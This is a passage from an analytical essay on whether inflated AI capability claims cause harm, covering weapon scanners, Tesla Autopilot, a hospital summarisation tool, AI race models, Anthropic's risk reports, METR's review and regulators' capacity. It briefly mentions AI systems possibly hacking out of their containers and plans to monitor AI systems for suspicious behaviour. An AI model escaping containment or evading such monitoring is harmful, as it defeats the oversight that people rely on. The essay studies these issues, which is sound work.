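The link between the claim and harm is much less certain, even for the stabbing. The claim may have contributed to the injury if the school would otherwise have had well-run metal detectors, but with no screening at all the knife would have got in anyway. The scanners may also keep weapons out by deterring students who expect a search. The Granite district calls them an "effective deterrent" and reports that fewer weapons have come onto campus since it installed them, though it hasn't ruled out other explanations. Because this deterrence depends on students believing the scanners work, an exaggerated claim could itself reduce the number of weapons until a failure makes the news.

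A lawsuit against another company, Omnilert, raises the same problem. NewsChannel 5 reports that a student wounded in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville alleges that the school's AI gun detection failed to spot the handgun before the shooting began. Even if he proves that, the failure alone wouldn't show that the school gave up some other protection because it believed an accuracy claim.

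### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane, keeps its distance from the car ahead and warns of collisions, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

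In August 2025 a Miami jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog (2025). The jury set the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla owes its share, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis when the driver was mainly to blame (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

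The jury heard about Elon Musk's public claims for Autopilot, which Tesla argued was unfair, according to Electrek (2026). The driver, McGee, testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle, the Associated Press reported. His testimony is direct evidence that a user overestimated the system, which is rare in these cases. It is weaker evidence that Tesla's marketing was the cause, because his belief may have come from using the system himself, and a driver being held responsible for a death has a reason to blame the car.

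The crash also had several causes. Just before it, McGee had pressed the accelerator to exceed the speed limit, which disabled the cruise control's braking, according to the Expert Institute. Tesla's 33% share of the blame also rested on faulty technology, according to Fortune (2025), so it doesn't measure the effect of Musk's claims.

An accident can have several causes that were each necessary. McGee wouldn't have crashed if he hadn't dropped his phone, and he might not have crashed if he had believed that the car couldn't stop for him. The claim could therefore be one of several causes. But because there were several, researchers can't learn from a single court case how often claims cause crashes. They would need to compare many drivers who heard different descriptions of similar systems.

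The California licensing case was about Tesla's product names, such as "Autopilot". In November 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations that Tesla's advertising implied its cars could drive themselves. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. Electrek reports that an administrative law judge rejected that argument and found that Tesla had deliberately chosen an ambiguous name in "Autopilot" to mislead buyers, which the law forbids.

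The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. The agency adopted the finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading but gave Tesla time to correct them, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had already changed the second name to make clear that drivers must supervise. By February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it kept its licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The ruling is strong evidence that the names overstated what the cars could do, but the DMV didn't need to show that any driver had relied on them.

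Tesla is only partly a case about corporate disclosure. In its annual reports, Tesla used the same product names but also told investors that the driver was still responsible for controlling the car, which made the filings more accurate than the names alone. Musk was much less cautious in his public forecasts about self-driving, including on earnings calls. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed an investor lawsuit over such statements. Drivers are more likely to have learned about Autopilot from its name, the showroom and Musk's public remarks than from a 10-K.

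### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 error

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' hospital records. Its marketing promised that the software would write clinical notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold. Hallucinations are false or misleading statements that the AI makes up.

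In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four Texas hospitals used the product, and that Paxton's office alleged the company's hallucination figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years and involves no payment. It also requires that hospital staff receive full information about how much to rely on the software, according to Legal Newsline.

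Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If one in 100,000 contained a severe error, about 54 patients' records would be affected, compared with 5,400 if the true rate were one in 1,000. A doctor who believes the lower rate has little reason to check a summary against the full record, so an allergy missing from the summary could go unnoticed when the pharmacy fills a prescription.

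The Texas case shows only that a state regulator doubted a safety figure that hospitals might have relied on. No public evidence proves any of the three links. Texas didn't publish its own estimate of the error rate, the allegations didn't involve an injured patient, and there is no data on whether doctors checked less carefully because of the advertised figures.

Pieces isn't clearly a disclosure case either. The company is private, so it files no annual reports, and the settlement concerned claims to customers. But its backers include health systems, so health systems may have heard the figures both as buyers and as investors.

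### Don't buyers test the product themselves?

The strongest objection is that a school district or hospital doesn't have to take a vendor's word. After the settlement, Evolv's interim chief executive praised customers' diligence in testing Express and said the inquiry was about "past marketing language", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

The cancellation results partly support him. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after using them for 45 days, presumably because those schools knew what they were getting. Only 5 of the 65 eligible customers cancelled, according to Evolv's 10-K. The company promoted the result in *Evolv Technology Announces that 92% of Customers Eligible to End Contracts* (2025). Its revenue also rose 40% in 2025, the year after the FTC's case, so many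 customers evidently want the scanners whatever they think of the old advertising.

But the customers' decision to stay is weak evidence that the claims never mattered. They had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, so by early 2025 they had organised their entrances and staff around the scanners, and they had 60 days to decide. They may also have learned much more about false alarms than about missed weapons, since weapons that nobody noticed would not appear in their data. In Rockford, Illinois, the school district's data included five knives detected and repeated alerts on laptops, according to NBC Chicago.

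Testing for missed weapons would have taken little effort. A scanner that catches 70% of knives has only about a 3% chance of detecting a knife every time if a guard carries it through ten times. A month-long pilot with ordinary students can easily miss the problem, because few or none of them may be carrying a knife, and the school will learn only about the knives the scanner catches. The guard's test has to use the sensitivity setting that the school will use every day.

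Rarer failures are much harder for a buyer to detect. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no such errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time doctor. A driver who has crossed 300 junctions without trouble can be 95% confident only that the system fails at fewer than one junction in 100, which is not nearly safe enough to stop watching the road.

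Buyers who can't test for a failure have to rely on the maker's figure or on someone else's test, so a compromised independent report may do more harm than an exaggerated brochure. Under the Texas agreement, Pieces can either explain what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. An explanation would help a hospital understand the claim, but only an audit would test it, which a hospital could hardly do itself.

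## Do capability claims change how much AI developers spend on safety?

Executives at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, follow what their rivals announce. They also decide how much money and staff time to spend on safety, and how much delay to accept for it. In theory, an executive who believes a rival's exaggeration might put less into safety. Two formal models of technology races support this, though in some cases the exaggeration does no harm or even helps. There is little direct evidence, and the best-documented error in a frontier developer's public statements is an understatement.

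### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random from a range that starts at zero. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions), and precautions slow it down:

score = capability − safety

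The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

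Suppose there are two teams, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and enmity is 1. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take complete precautions and each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55% but slightly lower its chance of both winning and succeeding, to about 49%.

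If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. The average chance of disaster is then 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9. The weaker team loses nothing by taking risks, so it takes no precautions and scores 0.9. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its safety level to about 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Had it known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.6. If the weaker team's capability were 0.1, the leader could take complete precautions and still win. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42%.

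The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other races:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, capabilities 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, capabilities 0 to 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, capabilities 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

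Knowing rivals' capabilities can therefore raise the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. They also point out the exception in the last row, where open information is safer than private information when enmity is moderate and capability matters little compared with cutting corners.

The race model assumes that precautions only slow a team down, which is too simple for AI companies because work that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. It also assumes a single winner, whereas several frontier developers sell competing models at the same time. The results show which incentives could exist but not how strong they are at any real company.

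### What changes when luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win by luck. How often that happens depends on "decisiveness", meaning how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A team whose score is 0.3 higher after subtracting safety wins 57% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 86% if it is 6, and more than 99% if it is 20.

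Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information has two opposite effects. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but they cut safety to win when they learn that they are close. In their main example, the second effect is larger only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, cutting safety improves a rival's chance of winning so little that open information makes the race safer.

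They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise risk unnecessarily, because it makes cutting corners look more worthwhile than it is. Such hype differs from a company exaggerating what its own product can do. A developer that tells investors the winner of the AI race will take the whole market makes the race look more decisive, even if it describes its own models accurately.

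Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as a historical example of an exaggerated capability. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The researchers argue that the boast was meant to discourage the Americans but hurried them instead.

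The missile example gives only limited support to the idea that a false claim can speed up a rival. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, but it built most of them after it knew the truth, so the false claim could explain most of the buildup only if the country had already committed to those missiles by 1961. The number of missiles also measures how fast a country built them, not how carefully.

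### What a believed exaggeration would do

This is an inference from the two models' formulas, since neither model is about lying. It assumes that the highest score always wins, that a rival fully believes the false claim, and that only the exaggerating team knows the truth. For a race like this, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the leader's safety level as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and the weaker team's as the leader's level multiplied by 1 minus enmity.

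Suppose enmity is 0.5, an honest developer has a capability of 1.2, and its rival has 0.4 but claims more. The honest developer wins in every row of this table, but how safely it wins depends on the rival's claim.

| Capability the rival claims | What the honest developer believes | Its safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the truth) | It is 0.8 ahead | 1 | 0% |
| 1.0 | It is 0.2 ahead | 0.4 | 60% |
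| 1.2 | The two are level | 0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | It is 0.3 behind | 0.3 | 70% |
| 2.5 | It is 1.3 behind | 0.5 | 50% |

Every exaggeration in the table leads to a worse outcome than the truth would. The most dangerous claim is one that makes the race look close. A much bigger exaggeration does less damage because the honest developer partly gives up on the race.

The exaggerating team is worse off too. It values a safe success by the honest developer at 0.5, so claiming 1.0 cuts its own expected outcome from 0.5 to 0.2. Within the model, a weak team has no reason to exaggerate, but a real start-up can raise more money by claiming to have nearly caught up. Its investors may lose their money, while everyone bears the extra risk of disaster.

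A team that is ahead has more to gain from exaggerating, and its exaggeration can make the race safer. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0 and its rival 0.9. If both know this, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader claims 1.6, the rival thinks it is hopelessly behind and raises its safety level to 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.4. The leader can then win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 40%.

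That benefit depends on enmity. If enmity is 1, the rival takes no precautions however far behind it thinks it is, and the chance of disaster stays at 90%. Similarly, in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a weaker competitor holds back from using a risky technology when the technology is not very capable or the rivalry is moderate. If several developers release models, a desperate one can also cause a disaster without taking the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more.

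A false claim can also lead developers to believe in a competitor that doesn't exist. In the two-team race where neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both take complete precautions if capabilities range up to 2 and enmity is 1. If they believe a third company is competing, each lowers its safety to two-thirds of the maximum, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%.

All of this requires rivals to believe the claim, and frontier developers are harder to fool than most investors. They can test a rival's model the day it is released, and they hire each other's staff. Claims about unreleased models seem most likely to mislead because they are harder to check.

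### What developers' own documents reveal

Documents from one frontier developer, Anthropic, show that competition affects its safety commitments. Its safety policy has had an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" since at least February 2026, when the company published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

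Anthropic gives investors a similar message in the S-1 for its planned share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as saying that the company will slow down only if the industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a departing employee who had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, told a newspaper that safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead.

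This is decent evidence that competition limits what Anthropic will promise, but weak evidence about the effect of exaggerated claims. Rivals' real progress would have the same effect, and none of these statements attributes the limits to a particular claim, true or false.

False claims by rivals could make a developer underestimate the risk its own model adds. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report considers both a model's total risk and the risk it adds given that other developers exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the yearly chance of some catastrophe by 3 in 10,000, and rivals claim their models already raise it by 2 in 10,000. The new model then seems to add only 1 in 10,000. If the rivals' models actually raise it by only 0.5 in 10,000, the new model adds 2.5 in 10,000. A developer that relied on added risk alone would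 approve a model that adds two and a half times as much risk as it thought. The total risk of 3 in 10,000 doesn't depend on what rivals claim, which is a good reason to report both figures.

The most direct test would be to see whether a developer's safety spending falls after a rival's announcement, but the result would be hard to interpret even with full accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and had committed to $895.4 billion of computing. The same chips can train a model or test it for dangerous behaviour, so the amount that goes to safety can't be worked out from the total. It is also unclear whether to measure the amount spent on safety or its share of the research budget. If a developer raises safety spending from $100 million to $150 million while its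 research budget grows from $1 billion to $3 billion, safety's share falls from 10% to 5%.

Testing time would be easier to compare than safety spending. A researcher could record how many weeks each developer spent on safety tests before each release, then check whether that time shrank after rivals announced a strong unreleased model. Later results for the rivals' models would show which announcements were inflated. If developers cut testing as much after the inflated announcements as after the accurate ones, that would be good evidence that false claims affect safety.

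### A developer that understated its progress

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed what Anthropic had published about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets an early-warning threshold for this speed-up. Zinner explains that one way to meet the threshold is to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and a continuing trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

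In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

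The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was also compatible with much slower progress. At a factor of 1.5, research that used to take a year takes eight months, and at 1.97 it takes about six. Someone who read only "less than two" couldn't tell which to prepare for.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that later evidence suggested the threshold seemed to have been crossed by November.

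The size of the acceleration is uncertain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The team's main benchmark estimate was 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on internal evidence that it could not publish.

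News coverage can drop qualifications like these. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not limit the finding to well-specified tasks. A rival that relied on this summary could overestimate Anthropic's progress even though neither Anthropic nor METR had exaggerated it.

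In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse.

### Can hiding progress make a race safer?

The published assessment omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, telling METR that it could help other developers go faster. Removing it also suited Anthropic commercially, but the race models give the argument some support. A developer that learns a rival's methods may catch up, and close races are more dangerous in these models.

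Understating a capability can also lead a rival to take more precautions. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, the earlier formulas give the leader a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster if both teams know the truth. If the weaker team convinces the leader that its capability is only 0.4, the leader takes complete precautions. The weaker team can then win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%.

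But the models include only the racing teams, so governments, customers and outside evaluators can't slow a team down. In practice, these groups can respond only to risks they know about. METR's main conclusion was public, so the redactions mostly kept outsiders from checking it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

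### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic revised its S-1 twice within about two weeks, and Zinner compared the versions. The table sets them beside the company's safety reports.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement about AI speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Faster, but by less than a factor of two |
| August | Private risk report | Central estimate just below two, plausibly above |
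| 26 October | Original S-1 | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 9 November | Safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

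The last two statements are compatible because the safety report is about one model, while Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is about the company's pace of progress. Anthropic based its decision on that overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy reasonably allows this. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it is finished, so a company that waits for proof may add safeguards too late.

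The filing seems to have been more informative than the safety reports. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. Strict liability for an S-1 may help explain the difference. METR's work may have contributed too. METR published its findings between the two amendments, and Anthropic would have seen them earlier because it had the right to redact them.

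An S-1 has its own biases, though. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound like a normal company. Some readers will take the claim that AI is doubling the pace of research as a warning, and others as a sales pitch. The claim is inflated if the company can't support it. Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it, and doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

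It is too early to tell whether meeting the threshold will change what Anthropic spends. The plans in its policy include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing more ambitious security research. In the November filing, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications". One company's documents also can't show whether other frontier developers tell investors more or less than they publish in their safety reports.

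### Which error matters more?

A developer that underrates its own model may release it without safeguards it needs. This is more dangerous than overrating the model, which wastes time and money on unnecessary testing and safeguards. Exaggerated claims are mostly the greater danger when they reach rivals, because making a race look close gives those rivals a reason to hurry.

The evidence on understatement is somewhat better, because an outside evaluator compared a public report with the private one and found that the public version understated the acceleration. It still doesn't show that anyone made a worse safety decision, since Anthropic's managers had the private figures and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Anthropic gave a clearer sign of an internal mistake when it admitted to investors that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

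The argument that overstatement makes rivals cut safety rests on the two race models and on historical examples such as the missile race. Such cuts could still be the bigger problem, because a developer that shortened its testing after hearing a rival's boast would have little reason to say so. The documented cases also depend on which developers give outsiders access. METR could identify the understatement only because Anthropic gave it the private report, so a developer that refused such access could be further from the truth in either direction without outsiders knowing.

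## Do inflated claims pull regulators' attention away from AI safety?

Officials also act on what AI companies say, and few of them can test a model the way a rival developer can. Inflated claims could distract them from AI safety by filling their time with fraud cases, steering safety policy towards the wrong dangers, or making them doubt true warnings. Staffing and case totals suggest that fraud cases take up very little of their time. The evidence on the other two effects is mostly arguments, a few experiments and two episodes from 2026.

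### Different agencies, mostly

| What the government wants to know | Who handles it in the United States | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company tell investors the truth? | The SEC, and the Justice Department for crimes | Delphia, Nate |
| Did it tell customers the truth? | The FTC and state authorities | Evolv, Pieces Technologies |
| Is the model itself dangerous? | Mainly the Commerce Department, with the National Security Agency (NSA) for cryptography | The June and December episodes below |

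A securities lawyer who compares a 10-K with a payroll can't judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. Dropping the SEC's AI cases wouldn't pay for any model testing at Commerce either, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on securities trades.

The Justice Department is the main exception, because it now works on both problems. Its prosecutors charged Nate's founder with AI fraud. In November 2026 it launched a Super Intelligence Task Force to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating AI (Bonk, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). On 3 December it published guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programs of companies that build or use AI, and officials stressed controls on AI agents and independent testing (EconoTimes, *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence*,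 2026). Time a prosecutor spends on a fraud case like Nate's is time not spent on a developer with poor controls. Still, the department took on this safety work while it was charging founders with AI fraud, so the fraud cases evidently didn't prevent it.

Political attention may be harder to share than staff. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed new AI regulations and that law enforcement agencies would rein in AI companies (Rozen and Slattery, 2026, *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed*). A government that prefers prosecution to safety rules could cite its fraud cases as proof that it already oversees AI companies. But Trump had opposed new rules before, and nothing suggests that AI-washing cases influenced his position.

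Policing what companies tell investors can also help safety. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, apparently without a separate announcement, that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet a threshold the company had set.

### How small the SEC's effort is

In February 2025 the SEC (2025) created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit of about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers. The first of the unit's seven priority areas is fraud that uses technologies such as AI. The others include hacking, takeovers of brokerage accounts and crypto fraud. If the staff were split evenly across the seven areas, about four people would cover AI, in an agency that planned for about 4,100 staff the following year. The unit replaced a crypto and cyber unit of about 50 people, as Graham, Rubin and colleagues (2025) note in *SEC Launches Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit Aimed at Safeguarding Investors*.

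Using AI to commit fraud also differs from exaggerating AI capabilities. Cloning a chief executive's voice to steal money fits that first priority better than a retailer's claim that its website is intelligent.

The SEC is also filing fewer enforcement actions, with 583 in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). That is a fall of 40% in two years, though the totals don't separate out AI cases. The SEC (2026) reported that 113 of the 348 actions were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people after a conviction or another order, which leaves 235 standalone cases. Ten AI-washing cases would be about 4% of those, and the actual number was probably lower, since GenesisAI is the only SEC case described earlier that falls in that year.

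Budget cuts and departures have reduced the SEC's capacity far more than AI cases could. The agency has lost hundreds of enforcement employees over the past two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. The enforcement division's funding fell from $694 million in fiscal 2025 to an estimated $607 million in 2026, and the White House proposed $634 million for 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026).

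Case counts lag behind regulators' attention, though. According to the SEC's account of its 2025 results, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a fraud case can take two years or more, so investigations into AI claims that began in 2025 may not appear in the counts until 2027.

### What the SEC is looking for

David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, told Reuters on 30 October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) links this to investors' fear of a bubble fed by circular deals, such as a chip maker investing in a developer that spends the money on its chips. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that Reuters identified no companies or filings under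 examination. Whether a developer can pay for its data centres is a separate question from whether its model works as described. Woodcock's staff haven't ignored the question of whether models work as described, since they are also looking for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

The SEC's examiners inspect investment advisers, brokers and exchanges, not AI developers. For fiscal 2026 they planned to check whether firms described their AI accurately, according to AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*. For fiscal 2027 they put more emphasis on how firms protect themselves against AI-generated phishing and faked voices, according to the law firm MoFo's reading of the two plans, cited by Hunter (2026) in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*. Critics fear that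 inflated claims distract regulators from real dangers, but this change moved some of the examiners' attention from inflated claims to a present danger from AI that works. Fee conflicts still lead the agenda for advisers, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*.

Counting how often an agency mentions AI would overstate its attention to AI claims. For example, according to WilmerHale, the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics is meant to help the agency's own staff spot anomalies and review documents faster. Its name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The order may make inflated claims harder to police. A software company that tells investors it sells "super intelligence" would be exaggerating by most technical definitions, but could reply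 that it was using the government's term.

### Do dramatic claims steer policy towards the wrong dangers?

In his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and spreads it. Suppose a company claims that its software can change what millions of people believe, and critics campaign against it without anyone checking the claim. The company may even gain, because its critics have told investors that the product is powerful. Officials then hold hearings about a power that may not exist, and have less time for actual safety problems, such as a security scanner that misses knives.

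Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that inventors may improve AI quickly, but businesses and public services will need decades to reorganise around it, which gives society time to adapt. They accept that AI can do serious harm, but they object to policies designed for a sudden superintelligence, especially limits on who may have powerful models, because such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather make society resilient to failures and attacks, whoever has the models.

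Butterick (2026) complains in *Big AI to humanity* that science-fiction scenarios mainly express fear and don't point to realistic policies. He has a stake, as a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies. But he doesn't dismiss every dramatic claim as hype, and he calls it plausible that AI systems could hack their way out of their containers.

The distraction argument assumes that attention to distant dangers displaces attention to present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the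 greater concern. This is good evidence about what people worry about after reading a headline, but weaker evidence about officials, because a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings a year even if its members worry about both kinds of danger.

Defenders of dramatic claims reply that many have come true, and that a claim can make a company look good and still be accurate. An official who had dismissed a forecast of the past year's rise in Remote Labor Index scores as marketing would have prepared for the wrong level of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they expect slow adoption rather than slow progress in capability. But dismissing an accurate claim is harmful when preparation takes years, such as replacing the cryptography in all of a government's networks.

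### June: two models withdrawn

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Both returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

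Whether an inflated claim misdirected officials here depends on whether they relied on their own tests or on a developer's description of what the models could do. The public can't tell which. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The models' quick return would fit equally well with a danger that officials had overestimated, a real problem that Anthropic fixed, or conditions that it accepted.

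The episode does weaken one part of the criti-hype argument, that alarming claims make a company look impressive and do it little harm. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of business from its two best models. If officials are ready to intervene like this, a developer that exaggerates its model's dangers may lose sales. The threat of intervention also gives developers a reason to understate real dangers, which would be worse for safety.

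The events of June also somewhat strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting models. Without published evidence, neither Congress nor other developers can tell whether the restriction made anyone safer or what would trigger another one.

### December: weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and withheld the methods. At first glance, a sceptic should distrust such a striking claim, because both companies profit from looking powerful and outsiders had no way to check it.

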